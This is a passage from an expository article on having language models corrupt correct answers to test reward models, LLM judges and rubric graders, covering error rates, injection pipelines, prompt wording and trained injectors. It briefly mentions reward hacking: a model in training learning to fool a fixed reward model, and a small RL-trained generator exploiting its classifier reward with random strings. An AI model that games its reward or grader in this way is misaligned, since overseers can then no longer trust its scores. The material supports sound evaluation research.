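# Using language models to corrupt correct answers for testing reward models and judges

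## What injected errors are for and how a pipeline makes them

An injected error is a mistake added to a correct answer on purpose, to test whether a grader catches it. The graders here are automatic, and most are themselves language models. They score other language models' answers during training, to determine which behaviour gets reinforced, or afterwards, to pick the best of several answers or produce a benchmark score. A grader that passes wrong answers does harm in all of these uses, so developers test their graders on wrong answers whose faults they already know. A common way to make such answers is to give a language model a correct solution and tell it to corrupt a step, a number, a claim or a line of code.

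Injecting errors has a precedent in software engineering called mutation testing, in which programmers check a test suite by planting faults in a working program and counting how many the tests detect. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly compares a list of grading criteria to the test suite and the answer under evaluation to the program.

### Reward models, judges and rubric graders

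A reward model is a model that scores answers, and developers use it to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe. People look at a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The preferred answer becomes the chosen response, the other one the rejected response. Developers then train a copy of a language model to output a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, and fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the preference:

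P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Under this formula, only the difference between two scores has meaning. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how small that difference can be. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The formula converts this gap of 0.01 into a 50.25% preference for the correct sentence. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored higher than the correct one, at 4.66.

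In a test set, the "rejected" response is the one that a good grader should score lower, whether or not a person rejected it.

A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. It needs no additional training. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, the prompt template and the scoring instructions together as the judge, and tests the combination.

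A rubric grader is a judge that scores an answer against a written list of criteria. In Yang and colleagues' version, the judge scores the answer on each criterion separately, and the total is the weighted sum of those scores. A rubric for a school arithmetic problem might give one point for setting up the right division, one for carrying it out and one for the final answer.

### How to count a grader's mistakes

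The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader scores the chosen response above the rejected response to the same prompt. Guessing gives 50%. Some test sets lower this baseline by adding wrong answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%.

Pairwise accuracy says little about a grader that has to accept or refuse a single answer. For that one needs two rates, with different denominators:

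- miss rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- false rejection rate = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

Many papers call these the false-positive and false-negative rates. The names can mislead because they depend on what counts as a positive. Dev and colleagues test whether a judge can spot violations, so they count a missed violation as a false negative.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, on 100 answers, of which 60 were wrong by the test's standard. The checker accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers, a miss rate of 0.167, and rejected none of the 40 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 0. Another checker, for JSON tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so its perfect score is misleading. The set held no correct calls, so the false rejection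 rate had a denominator of zero, and Ray reports it as not applicable.

A program that rejects every answer has a miss rate of zero, so a low miss rate alone doesn't show that a grader is good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of graders, cites a less extreme case, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. On test sets with synthetically corrupted wrong answers, it missed only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The survey combines the two rates as J = 1 − miss rate − false rejection rate, which is 0.588 here. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

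Both rates also decide how far one can trust the figure that benchmark tables usually print, the share of answers the judge passed. If a fraction θ of the answers is truly correct, the expected share passed is

θ × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − θ) × miss rate

If half the answers were correct, math-verify's rates would make the table show about 58% instead of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this bias, which raises weak models' scores and lowers strong models' scores, and proposes estimating both rates on a separate set of human-labelled answers.

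The same two rates apply to a single line of a rubric. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines a false accept as the judge marking a required element present when the answer lacks it, and a false reject as the judge marking an element absent when the answer contains it. The paper uses 210 short answers, with ten required elements for each question. Whoever constructed the answers put each element in or left it out, so it is certain which elements each answer contains.

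### Why not simply collect real mistakes?

Calculating any of these rates requires a true label for every answer. Builders do use natural errors, the mistakes a model made while trying to answer correctly, as wrong answers, but this causes several difficulties.

Suitable pairs of correct and incorrect answers can be scarce. For the programming part of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt from GPT-4o and ran unit tests on them. Each prompt needed at least one correct and one incorrect answer, so they couldn't use prompts that the model always or never solved. The test set included 228 of the 984 prompts.

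Labels are expensive when no unit test can check the answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to label the first wrong step in each of several thousand model-written mathematical solutions. They hired annotators with doctoral-level training and assigned three to each solution, adding up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because the annotators did not reach agreement. Outside mathematics, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three annotators per solution for *LSR-Ben*, with up to two rounds in which the annotators read and rebutted each other's reasons, and still discarded about 15%.

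Checking only the final answer against a key takes much less work, but it misses errors in solutions that still reach the correct answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step for grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% for the hardest olympiad set. The check is therefore less reliable on hard problems, where testers most want to know how well the grader performs.

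*StructReward* (2026) injects errors because a naturally wrong solution may contain several mistakes that interact. If a grader rejects such a solution, the tester cannot tell which mistake caused the rejection. With an injected error, the tester has a record of its location and type, along with a correct version of the same solution.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

Take a problem that a ten-year-old could check. Pens cost 2 dollars for three; what do twelve pens cost? The answer is 8 dollars.

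The pipeline starts from a correct answer, called the **seed solution**. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took theirs from PRM800K, a public collection of mathematical solutions with a human verdict on every step, and kept only solutions that were correct throughout. They used these to build *PRMBENCH*, a test set for models that grade reasoning step by step. Yang and colleagues have a language model write a new seed solution. In the pens example, the seed solution has three lines: three pens cost 2 dollars; 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups; 4 × 2 = 8 dollars.

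**Instruction.** The builder then tells another model, the injector, which error to add. *SeaPO* (2025) prints its prompt in full. The injector receives the question, the original response, and the name and description of an error type. It is told to return a revised response that clearly contains the error, without any explanation or note. The error type usually comes from an error taxonomy, a fixed list of the kinds of mistake the builder wants to cover. Song and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each class of error.

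**Generation.** The injector rewrites the solution. Some builders ask for several versions and keep the usable ones; Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, generate three candidates per theorem and strategy. The pen problem allows at least these three corruptions:

| Version | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed solution | Three pens cost 2 dollars. 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. 4 × 2 = 8. | 8 dollars |
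| (a) Slip carried through | Three pens cost 2 dollars. 12 ÷ 3 = 5 groups. 5 × 2 = 10. | 10 dollars |
| (b) Misread condition | Each pen costs 2 dollars. 12 × 2 = 24. | 24 dollars |
| (c) Wrong line, right answer | Three pens cost 2 dollars. 12 ÷ 3 = 5 groups. 4 × 2 = 8. | 8 dollars |

Builders sometimes ask for errors like version (c). One error recipe in *Mubric* tells the injector to keep the final answer but add an invalid reasoning step. Whether the result counts as wrong depends on what the grader is for. Gupta and Joshi treat this as the designer's decision: accepting version (c) is a miss if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but correct if only the final figure matters.

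**Label check.** Injectors do not always produce the requested error, so a pipeline has to check that the corrupted answer is wrong and the seed solution is right. *SeaPO* asks a language model whether the answer contains the described error. Yang and colleagues' checking model also judges whether the defect makes the answer worse. Liu and colleagues, who injected factual errors into chat answers, had people verify both answers in every pair. Song and colleagues had volunteers inspect a tenth of their set and found over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable. The choice of check can affect which answers are kept. *SeaPO*'s check would accept version (c) because it contains the false division, but a check that compares the final figure with 8 dollars would reject it.

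**Filtering.** Other rules remove candidates based on their form. *StructReward* keeps a sample only if exactly one step changed materially and the whole response still parses. Read literally, this rule would keep version (c) and drop version (a), where the slip alters two lines. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of long records of AI agents using tools. It discards an edited record if the edit changes the user's request, or if the record's length or formatting would reveal which one in the pair was edited.

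The share of material that survives filtering varies widely. *FormalRx* (2026), which corrupts translations of mathematical statements into a formal language, started with about 17,000 correct pairs of statement and translation, from which its injector wrote 70,000 faulty versions. About 56,000 of these compiled, and 52,521 of those passed a label check by a second model, so three quarters of the candidates reached the data set. Liu and colleagues started with 519 chat prompts and kept 183 according to the paper's text, or 129 according to its table of statistics.

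**Pairing.** Finally, the pipeline pairs the corrupted answer, as the rejected response, with its seed solution, as the chosen one. Wang and colleagues build their pairs from a larger pool. They mix pairs that are close in quality with pairs that are far apart, control for length, and have a judge compare the two responses directly before they include a pair. A set can also contain more than two responses. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) expands each of 720 correctly answered solutions into an untouched control and one copy for each of four error types, for a total of 3,600 texts. Some of its edits damage the reasoning but leave the final answer correct, as in version (c). Another replaces the correct final value with a wrong number wherever it appears, so that the reasoning supports the wrong answer, much as in version (a). The untouched copies are needed to compute a false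 rejection rate.

### Rule-based edits, model-written corruptions and natural errors

A short script could also have corrupted the pen solution, for example by adding one to the last number so that the final line reads 4 × 2 = 9. Such a rule-based edit takes almost no compute and does the same thing every time, but it changes characters without regard to their meaning. It could not easily produce version (b), where the price of a group becomes the price of a pen and the rest of the working has to follow. Yang and colleagues say they use a language model because they want changes of meaning, which fixed transformations cannot make.

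A natural error might read exactly like version (b). A model that misread the offer without being asked to make a mistake would also write that each pen costs 2 dollars and arrive at 24. Injected and natural errors differ in how they are produced, and whether they also differ in their text is an empirical question.

Some projects use rule-based, model-written and natural errors together. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tests whether models correct mistakes in their own output, progresses from trivial questions with answers off by one or flipped, to multi-step school problems with reasoning errors injected by GPT-4.1, to PRM800K solutions with genuine model errors. A second model confirmed that GPT-4.1's errors led to wrong answers. In Wang and colleagues' test set, 70% of the agent records come from natural runs, 22% from model-written edits and 8% from rule-based edits.

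### The argument that injected errors have to support

Developers care about a grader's catch rate on injected errors, which is one minus its miss rate, because it seems to indicate how well the grader will catch the mistakes that occur in use. This inference needs three premises.

*Premise 1.* The corrupted answer is wrong, and the original is right.

*Premise 2.* The injected error is like the errors the grader will meet in use.

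*Premise 3.* The grader rejects the corrupted answer because of the error.

*Conclusion.* The grader's catch rate on injected errors predicts its catch rate in use.

The pens example shows why the test needs each premise. Suppose the injector changes "8 dollars" to "800 cents". The answer is still right, so a good grader accepts it, but the test records a missed error. Premise 1 has failed, and the grader looks worse than it is.

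To illustrate Premise 2, suppose a grader catches 95% of arithmetic slips like version (a) and 40% of misreadings like version (b). On a test set with nine slips for every misreading, it catches 89.5% of the wrong answers. If the model it grades in practice makes seven misreadings for every three slips, the same grader catches 56.5%. The catch rate can also change if errors of the same type are easier or harder to notice in the test set than in practice.

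Premise 3 fails if the injector leaves a trace, which is a feature other than the error that shows the text was altered or machine-written. For example, an injector adding the error 12 ÷ 3 = 5 might write "divided by" where the rest of the solution uses a sign. A grader that relies on this wording rejects the answer without doing the division. The test counts this as a catch, but the grader would not catch a natural error that lacked the odd wording.

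Premise 1 depends entirely on the label check. Premise 2 depends on how the prompt's wording affects which errors appear, whether the injector is trained or works as an agent, how hard the errors are to notice, and how closely they resemble the errors models make unprompted. Training the injector also raises a further concern about Premise 1, because the training may reward answers that graders accept, including correct ones. Premise 3 depends on the traces an injector leaves in the text. Rubric graders allow a finer test of Premise 3, because one can see whether they took points off under the criterion that the error violates or elsewhere.

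## How the wording of the prompt decides which errors appear

A prompt for spoiling the pen solution can specify the kind of mistake, the line it appears in, the number of mistakes, how obvious they are, and whether the later lines follow from the mistake or stay as they were. Anything the prompt leaves open depends on the injector. "Make this answer wrong" could produce the arithmetic slip or the misread price. A builder who runs that prompt on a thousand problems gets whatever mix of errors the injector tends to produce, and Premise 2 depends on that mix.

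### What the prompts fix

The loosest prompts ask only for an error. *SeaPO*, which generates wrong answers to train models to avoid them, has an "untargeted" condition in which the model rewrites a good answer without being given an error type. After training, this condition's scores were identical on every benchmark to those of the condition that asked for "Major" errors. The two conditions probably used the same prompt, so even the untargeted prompt seems to have specified how bad the answer should be.

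The severity prompts have four levels: Minor (few errors), Moderate (a medium number), Major (many) and Critical (an almost entirely incorrect answer). GPT-4o was asked to write a prompt that turns a correct answer into one that "matches the specified error severity". The levels are based on how much of the answer is wrong, regardless of the consequences, so a medical answer with one wrong dosage would count as Minor. The injector chooses the type and location of the errors.

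A prompt can also specify little beyond a wrong final answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating a reward model while using it to train another model, because a model in training can learn to fool a reward model that never changes. Each update starts with a solution that math-verify, the rule-based checker, accepts as correct. An assistant model rewrites the reasoning so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker doesn't mark the result as incorrect. Versions (a) and (b) of the pen solution would meet this requirement, but version (c) would not, because its total is correct despite the false line.

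The rewritten answers are used only for these updates. The reward model, VerifyRM, was first trained on about 58,700 ordinary answers from eleven language models. Hong and colleagues also report that math-verify recognised only 345 of 549 correct answers on a benchmark, mostly because it could not read unusual formats. A rewrite that kept the right answer but put it in an unusual format could therefore be labelled wrong in the training data.

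Most builders who want to test a grader on particular weaknesses name the type of error in the prompt. *SeaPO*'s main template names one of three types (correctness, logic or hallucination). The injector must "clearly incorporate the specified error", but the template sets no limit on the number of errors, their place or the length of the text. In one of the paper's examples of a hallucination, the injector replaced the atoms in an answer with "tiny invisible fairies" and renamed atomic theory "fairy theory". The error is clear, as the prompt required, but a grader needs very little knowledge of science to reject it.

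*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that asks for a wrong step that will "appear natural and believable in the context of the reasoning process". The prompt has the model summarise the solution, identify where the reasoning could plausibly go astray, and then write the wrong step in the style of the steps around it.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o corrupt solutions in eight ways, each with its own prompt. The type of corruption named in the prompt can determine whether the result is wrong at all. One prompt is for adding redundant steps, which they say do not affect correctness. A grader that accepts such a solution fails this part of the test, although it has made no mistake about the mathematics. Other classes contain plain errors, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one, or a theorem that holds in another domain but not in this problem. A ninth class in the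 test set contains only alternative correct solutions from another model.

A builder can also give the injector a list of error types and let it choose. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o examples of various error types and told it to inject several errors at random into correct science solutions. This instruction doesn't make the choice random, as drawing lots would, so the types, places and number of errors depend on the injector. Ai and colleagues picked problems that were fairly easy for GPT-4o so that it could make reasonable errors in them. They concede that the method "sacrifices some realism", and they used it only for part of their training data. The wrong answers in their test set came from ten models trying to solve the problems.

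*FormalRx* uses a longer list of error types and much stricter rules. Its injector, Claude Sonnet 4, receives a theorem in ordinary language together with a correct translation into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The injector identifies which of the taxonomy's 28 types of mistranslation could apply to the statement and writes one altered version for each, about four per theorem on average. The error must be "the kind a human formalizer could plausibly write", and the injector should change only what that error requires, leaving names, parameter order and coding style as they were.

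The prompt also includes examples of a good batch and a bad one to discourage repetitive errors. In the good batch, the injector swaps one way of building a set for another, drops a constraint, and flips a quantifier. In the bad batch, it changes the end of a range from 100 to 101, then to 99, then to 101 again in a different notation.

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model to add exactly one new bug to a program, chosen from a taxonomy with five levels: input and output, variables and data, logic and conditions, loops, and functions. Many of the programs already contain a human programmer's bug, which the model has to leave in place. The model also reports the new bug's level and position in the file.

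| Prompt | Type | Place | Number of errors | Tone and form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SeaPO*, by type | Builder names one of three | Injector chooses | Open | Error must be clear; no notes |
| *SeaPO*, by severity | Injector chooses | Injector chooses | From a few to nearly everything | No notes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Injector picks one of two on offer | Injector chooses and reports it | One step | Believable, in the style of the other steps |
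| *FormalRx* | Injector picks all that apply from 28 | Depends on the type | One small change per version | Realistic; must compile; names and style unchanged |
| Granger and colleagues | Injector picks one of five | Injector chooses and reports it | Exactly one | No comments or changes of formatting |

The 28 error types in the taxonomy are unevenly represented in the finished *FormalRx* data. The two largest groups are missing premises (13.8% of the errors) and wrong conclusions (9.1%), even though the taxonomy treats both as fallbacks for errors that fit nothing more specific. The smallest group, confusion between integration and differentiation, has 58 examples out of 52,521, so missing premises carry about 125 times as much weight in an overall score. Some of this imbalance must come from the theorems, since few of them involve integrals and nearly all have premises. The rest comes from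 the injector's choices, but the two effects can't be separated using the published counts.

### Two types at a time

Zeng and colleagues wanted wrong reasoning steps in fourteen subjects, from law to physics, to train a reward model that scores each step. Their injector, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, could make five types of error: a step that contradicts earlier steps, an irrelevant step, a false statement of fact, a false assumption about the question, or a misreading of information in the question. To control the mix while leaving the injector some choice, they had a program draw two of the five types at random and list them in each prompt. The injector had to use one of the two.

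Five error types form ten pairs, and each type belongs to four of them. Suppose each prompt offers one pair, all pairs are used equally often, and the injector always picks the type that is higher in a fixed ranking. It then uses the top-ranked type in 40% of prompts, the next three in 30%, 20% and 10%, and the lowest-ranked type in none. If every prompt offered all five types, the same injector would use the top-ranked type every time. Offering pairs therefore limits any one type to about 40% of the errors, but it doesn't guarantee that all five types appear.

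Naming one random error type in each prompt would request each type about equally often, but some requests would be for errors that don't suit the solution. The pen problem, for instance, has plenty to misread but hardly any outside facts to get wrong. If the prompt names two types to choose from, the injector can usually avoid the one that fits worse.

Zeng and colleagues report a total of 73,829 injected steps but do not break them down by type, so it is unclear how varied the errors were. Adding these steps to the reward model's training data brought no significant improvement. In an appendix, they report that the injected steps gave some help in subjects far from mathematics under weighted majority voting. This method samples many solutions to a question, adds up the reward model's scores for each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

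The weak result may be due more to the rest of the training data than to the injected errors. The reward model's training data already included 47,163 wrong steps from a smaller Llama model's genuine attempts at solutions, so more wrong steps might have added little, whatever their quality. The experiment also measured how useful the errors were for training, and errors that add nothing to training could still be good test items.

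### The type requested and the type delivered

Test set builders usually label each wrong answer with the error type they asked for in the prompt. If the injector sometimes makes a different type of error, the results by type will be wrong. Take again a grader that catches 95% of arithmetic slips and 40% of misreadings. Suppose that when the builder asks for misreadings, a fifth of the answers contain arithmetic slips instead. The measured catch rate for misreadings will be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, which understates the grader's main weakness.

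*SeaPO* checked delivery by showing the answers to two large models and asking, for each type, whether the answer contained an error of that kind. The number of yes answers rose steeply after injection:

| Checking model | Answers checked | Hallucination found | Logic error found | Correctness error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Before injection | 6,515 | 11,249 | 12,367 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | After injection | 47,069 | 45,815 | 43,577 |
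| Llama3.1-70B | Before injection | 8,582 | 9,891 | 10,307 |
| Llama3.1-70B | After injection | 46,995 | 43,044 | 38,894 |

The injector clearly responds to the request, but its failure rate is harder to determine from these counts because the paper doesn't state how many answers the models checked for each type. The source data set has about 64,000 prompts. If the injector received all of them for every type, the two models found the requested error in 61% to 74% of cases.

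The counts also don't show whether an answer contains only the requested type of error. In one example, the question is whether it is true or false that exams are the best way to measure knowledge, and the original answer is "False", because other methods exist. The prompt requested a correctness error. The new answer keeps the verdict "False" but then states that exams are the only way and that all other methods are invalid. This is a contradiction, which *SeaPO*'s definitions list under logic, so a checking model could reasonably mark both types as present.

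*FormalRx* gives the fullest account of what happens between requesting an altered statement and getting a usable one. A quarter of the altered statements failed, some at compilation and others at the label check, and the two kinds of failure mean different things.

The compiler rejected 14,159 of the 70,832 statements, a fifth of the total. The builders want errors of meaning in code that otherwise works, and compiling shows only that a statement is well-formed Lean. According to the paper, most of the failures occurred because some statements use names that newer Lean releases have dropped. Others occurred because the checking server loads Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, before it reads the statement, and then rejects statements taken from Mathlib as duplicates. In one of the printed failures, the injector does seem to have confused two functions that are both called "range". Overall,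 though, the rejections are weak evidence of whether the injector made the errors it was aiming for. They could still have changed the mix of error types, if some types break the code more often than others. The paper gives the compile rates by source, about 81% for benchmark problems and 79% for Mathlib, but not by error type.

The label check, which also re-tagged the error types, removed 4,152 statements, or 7% of those that compiled, because they did not receive a stable and unambiguous type. This loss is relevant to whether the injector produced the errors it was asked for. But the check is less independent than one caption suggests. The caption describes the checker as a second model, while the text identifies both the injector and the checker as Claude Sonnet 4 with different prompts. The checker is also given the injector's tag and a note that begins "I assume most original_target_gaps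 are reliable". If a statement contains several changes, the checker reports only the most important one, so a statement with two errors can pass as having one.

A surviving statement may have a different error type from the one the injector intended, because the checker could also correct the tag. One theorem says that a number is a prime power if and only if it can be written in a certain form. The injector weakened "if and only if" to "only if" and tagged this as a wrong conclusion. The checker kept the altered statement but changed its tag to misuse of a logical connective, because the taxonomy gives an error's nature priority over its location. *FormalRx* doesn't count such changes, so the figure of 52,521 can't be read as the number of requests that the injector fulfilled.

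People with experience in Lean and related fields judged whether the injector had chosen a suitable error type and really introduced it. They accepted the injection in 188 of 240 judgments (78%). In a separate set of 240 judgments on the re-tagging, they accepted 207 (86%). The paper also reports a manual spot check of 200 finished examples, in which 98% of the labels were right. The re-tagging review and the spot check concern nearly the same question, but their results differ by twelve points. The 86% figure seems the safer guide because it comes from annotators with written guidelines, who agreed on 36 of the 38 re-tagging cases that two of them judged.

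Some of the disagreement lies in the taxonomy. *FormalRx* designed its 28 types so that no error could belong to two of them, but the definitions overlap in places. One printed example starts from the identity

a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² − 2ab + 2b²)(a² + 2ab + 2b²)

and removes the parentheses around the first factor, so that only its last term multiplies the second factor. The paper files this under operator precedence. Yet the definition of another type, operator confusion, also covers changes of precedence through parentheses, and the prompt's priority rule favours that type in ambiguous cases. Two careful people could give this error different labels, and both could cite the taxonomy.

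The most basic way a model can fail at this task is to return the text unchanged. Song and colleagues had volunteers inspect solutions that GPT-4o had been asked to alter, and over 98% differed from the originals. These solutions had already passed a format filter, so the raw output may have been worse. The volunteers approved a smaller share of the changes themselves, so GPT-4o seems to have nearly always changed something but somewhat less often made the requested change correctly and reasonably.

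The *FormalRx* prompt forbids "identical output, whitespace-only edits, and pure variable renames". It also lets the injector answer that an error type does not apply when no version of that error would compile. *SeaPO*'s prompt requires an error in every case, so when the requested type doesn't suit the text, the injector must either force it in or make a different error.

### How much depends on the injector

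Isolating the effect of wording requires using the same injector and similar seed solutions with different prompts. Song and colleagues' data come close to this. GPT-4o made all the changes, and each of the eight prompts produced between 750 and 758 test cases, from questions of almost equal average length. The errors still differ in number and position as well as type. Solutions with circular reasoning have 10.3 steps on average, of which 2.8 are wrong, and the first wrong step is around the fifth. Solutions from the prompt that asked for a false statement made with great confidence have 14.2 steps on average, of which 1.7 are wrong, and the first error comes after the eleventh. Anyone who compares a grader's results on these two types is therefore also comparing early errors with late ones, and several wrong steps with one or two.

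The severity prompts in *SeaPO* had a similar side effect, as asking for more severe errors also produced worse writing. Two judges rated a sample of answers out of ten for structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency, and were told to ignore factual errors. Qwen2.5-72B gave the Minor answers 7.30, the Moderate ones 7.05, the Major ones 6.51 and the Critical ones 3.46. DeepSeek-V3 put them in the same order. Some drop is natural, since an answer full of errors tends to contradict itself. But the Critical answers were so poorly written that a grader could reject them without noticing a single false claim. Prompts that asked for hallucinations often led to noticeably shorter answers, although the template doesn't mention length.

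*SeaPO* also trained a model on the output of each prompt and measured its average score on a range of benchmarks. The score was 64.3 before this training. It rose to 68.5 with wrong answers from the untargeted prompt, to between 68.3 and 69.9 with those from the prompts for a single error type, and to 70.2 with a mix of all three types. The differences between prompts are small, and they measure how useful the wrong answers were for training, which is only loosely related to what errors they contained.

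Changing the injector made a larger difference in the same kind of experiment. The average score was 66.4 with errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 70.2 with errors from a 7-billion model, and 71.0 with errors from a 72-billion model. The contrast was sharpest on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Errors from the smallest model raised the score there from 42.4 to 44.8, while errors from either larger model raised it to 60.2. The smallest model must have written something different in response to the same request. *SeaPO* attributes the difference to the smallest model's weaker ability to introduce errors, but it did not compare the types of error that the three injectors produced.

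An even bigger change is to use no language model at all. *FormalRx* altered the same 17,825 correct translations with six fixed rules, such as changing a constant or an exponent, or negating an equation. A grader trained on these edits had a miss rate of 94.7% on the project's test set, against 16.4% for one trained on Claude's errors. It had learned to spot the few edits that the rules make and passed almost everything else. The comparison somewhat favors the second grader, because Claude also wrote the errors in the test set. Even so, a miss rate near 95% shows that learning to find one family of injected errors can help very little with finding another.

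The most direct way to separate the injector's effect from the prompt's would be to give two models identical instructions and compare their errors. Granger and colleagues gave GPT-5 and OpenAI's much smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, the same template and the same programs in C++, Python and Java, and each model produced 4,404 buggy versions. The settings differed slightly, since GPT-5 ran with its provider's defaults and gpt-oss-20b with fixed sampling values. The paper breaks down the error types by whether the program already had a human bug, but it combines the two models' results, so it does not show whether their errors differed.

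The injectors also assigned the type labels in this data set. An automatic check covered syntax and compilation, but Granger and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a plausible bug or a program that runs. If one model tends to call its bugs logic errors and the other calls the same kind of bugs data errors, a count of the labels would show a difference that isn't in the bugs. The data are public and the two models' programs are stored separately, so someone could draw a sample from each, hide which model wrote which, and have programmers classify the bugs. That would show how far the two injectors differ under one prompt and how often each one's bugs were of the type it reported.

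## Injectors that are trained or that work as agents

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 are trained far more to answer correctly than to make mistakes. A builder can fine-tune an injector on real mistakes, reward it for errors that a grader misses, or give it tools to run the altered code and try again. These methods change which errors appear. Rewarding an injector when the grader accepts its answer also puts Premise 1 at risk, because the grader accepts correct answers too.

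### What plain prompting tends to produce

Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, first prompted models, mostly small open ones, to put bugs into Python programs. The bugs were often simple and easy to notice. The researchers found similar problems in DebugBench, an older set of buggy programs that GPT-4 made from correct ones. A grader could reject some of these programs without understanding the code, since one contains the comment "Here is the bug" and another has a variable whose value is "bug introduction".

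More than half of DebugBench's Python programs (832 of 1,414) can't be parsed, so Python can't run them. Some of these programs are what the builders asked for, because DebugBench's error types include missing colons and unclosed strings, which always break the syntax. Szalontai and colleagues, however, see the unparseable programs as a weakness of using prompted models.

Another common failure is returning the program unchanged. When Szalontai and colleagues first fine-tuned models to write out the whole buggy program, many outputs were still identical to the input. This is probably because the buggy program differs only slightly from the original, so a model that copies every line gets nearly all of the output right.

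More capable systems can have a related problem. The injector in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) is an agent that works on whole software repositories with a command line and an editor. When given a plain prompt, it produced bugs that were superficial one-line changes.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in 2024

An early comparison of the two methods comes from grammar correction. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) had few faulty sentences for training correctors in Estonian, German and Ukrainian. To produce more, they reversed human corrections and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to turn correct sentences into faulty ones. About 9,000 pairs were enough for Estonian. For comparison, they prompted GPT-3.5 with instructions and four examples. Their first prompt left out some types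 of error, so they named the missing types, added examples and made the sampling more random.

They then trained correctors on 100,000 sentences from each injector, followed by a smaller set of human errors. The final scores differed by less than 0.7 points out of 100 in all three languages. Before the human errors were added, the correctors trained on the fine-tuned injector's sentences had scored 2.5 points higher for German and 6.2 higher for Ukrainian, but very slightly lower for Estonian.

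The errors themselves differed more than these scores suggest. Luhtaru and colleagues labelled the edits in 100 Estonian sentences from each injector. The fine-tuned model's mix of error types was closer to that of human learners, but more of its edits were problematic:

| Share of all edits | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Prompted GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text or loss of important words | 22.7% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
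| Word altered beyond recognition | 3.8% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Synonym swap, optional change or accidental correction | 19.1% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| All problematic edits | 45.7% | 34.3% | 25.6% |

The third row matters most for Premise 1 because its edits generally leave the sentence no worse than before. The three injectors hardly differ in that row. The fine-tuned model did worse overall mainly because it invented text or dropped important words, which are not mistakes a learner would make.

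*RILEC* (2026) made a similar comparison for mistakes that Russian speakers make in English. It used reinforcement learning to train five copies of DistilGPT2, a very small model, one for each type of mistake. A classifier trained to recognise that type supplied the reward. The rewards rose during training, but a manual check of 50 outputs per type showed that two of the five copies had failed. One was supposed to write Russian words in English letters, such as "cassa" for a cashier, but it wrote random strings that vaguely resembled such words, which the classifier had apparently rewarded.

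The prompted models in *RILEC*, accessed in July 2024, varied widely in how often they reproduced the requested kind of mistake. Claude 2 did so in 38 of 40 sentences, Mistral in half, and GPT-3.5 in none. Luhtaru and colleagues had obtained usable errors from GPT-3.5, but they only asked it to add errors to a given sentence. *RILEC* gave the model the harder task of finding the mistakes in ten sentences and reproducing them in new ones.

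*RILEC* then trained an error detector on each kind of data. The detector trained on Claude 2's sentences scored 71.2 out of 100, and the one trained on the reinforcement-learning data, in which rule-based edits replaced the two failed types, scored 71.8. The Claude 2 data had 556 sentences, about an eighth as many as the other set's 4,583. On 70 further sentences by real learners, the detector trained on Claude 2's data found 8 errors and the other found 15. Prompting nearly matched reinforcement learning on the benchmark, but it's less clear that it did on real learners' writing.

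### Writing the bug as a diff

Szalontai and colleagues kept fine-tuning but changed what the model had to write. Their injector outputs a diff, a listing that marks the lines to remove with a minus sign and the lines to add with a plus sign. A diff for version (a) of the pen solution would look like this:

```
  Three pens cost 2 dollars.
- 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups.
+ 12 ÷ 3 = 5 groups.
- 4 × 2 = 8 dollars.
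+ 5 × 2 = 10 dollars.
```

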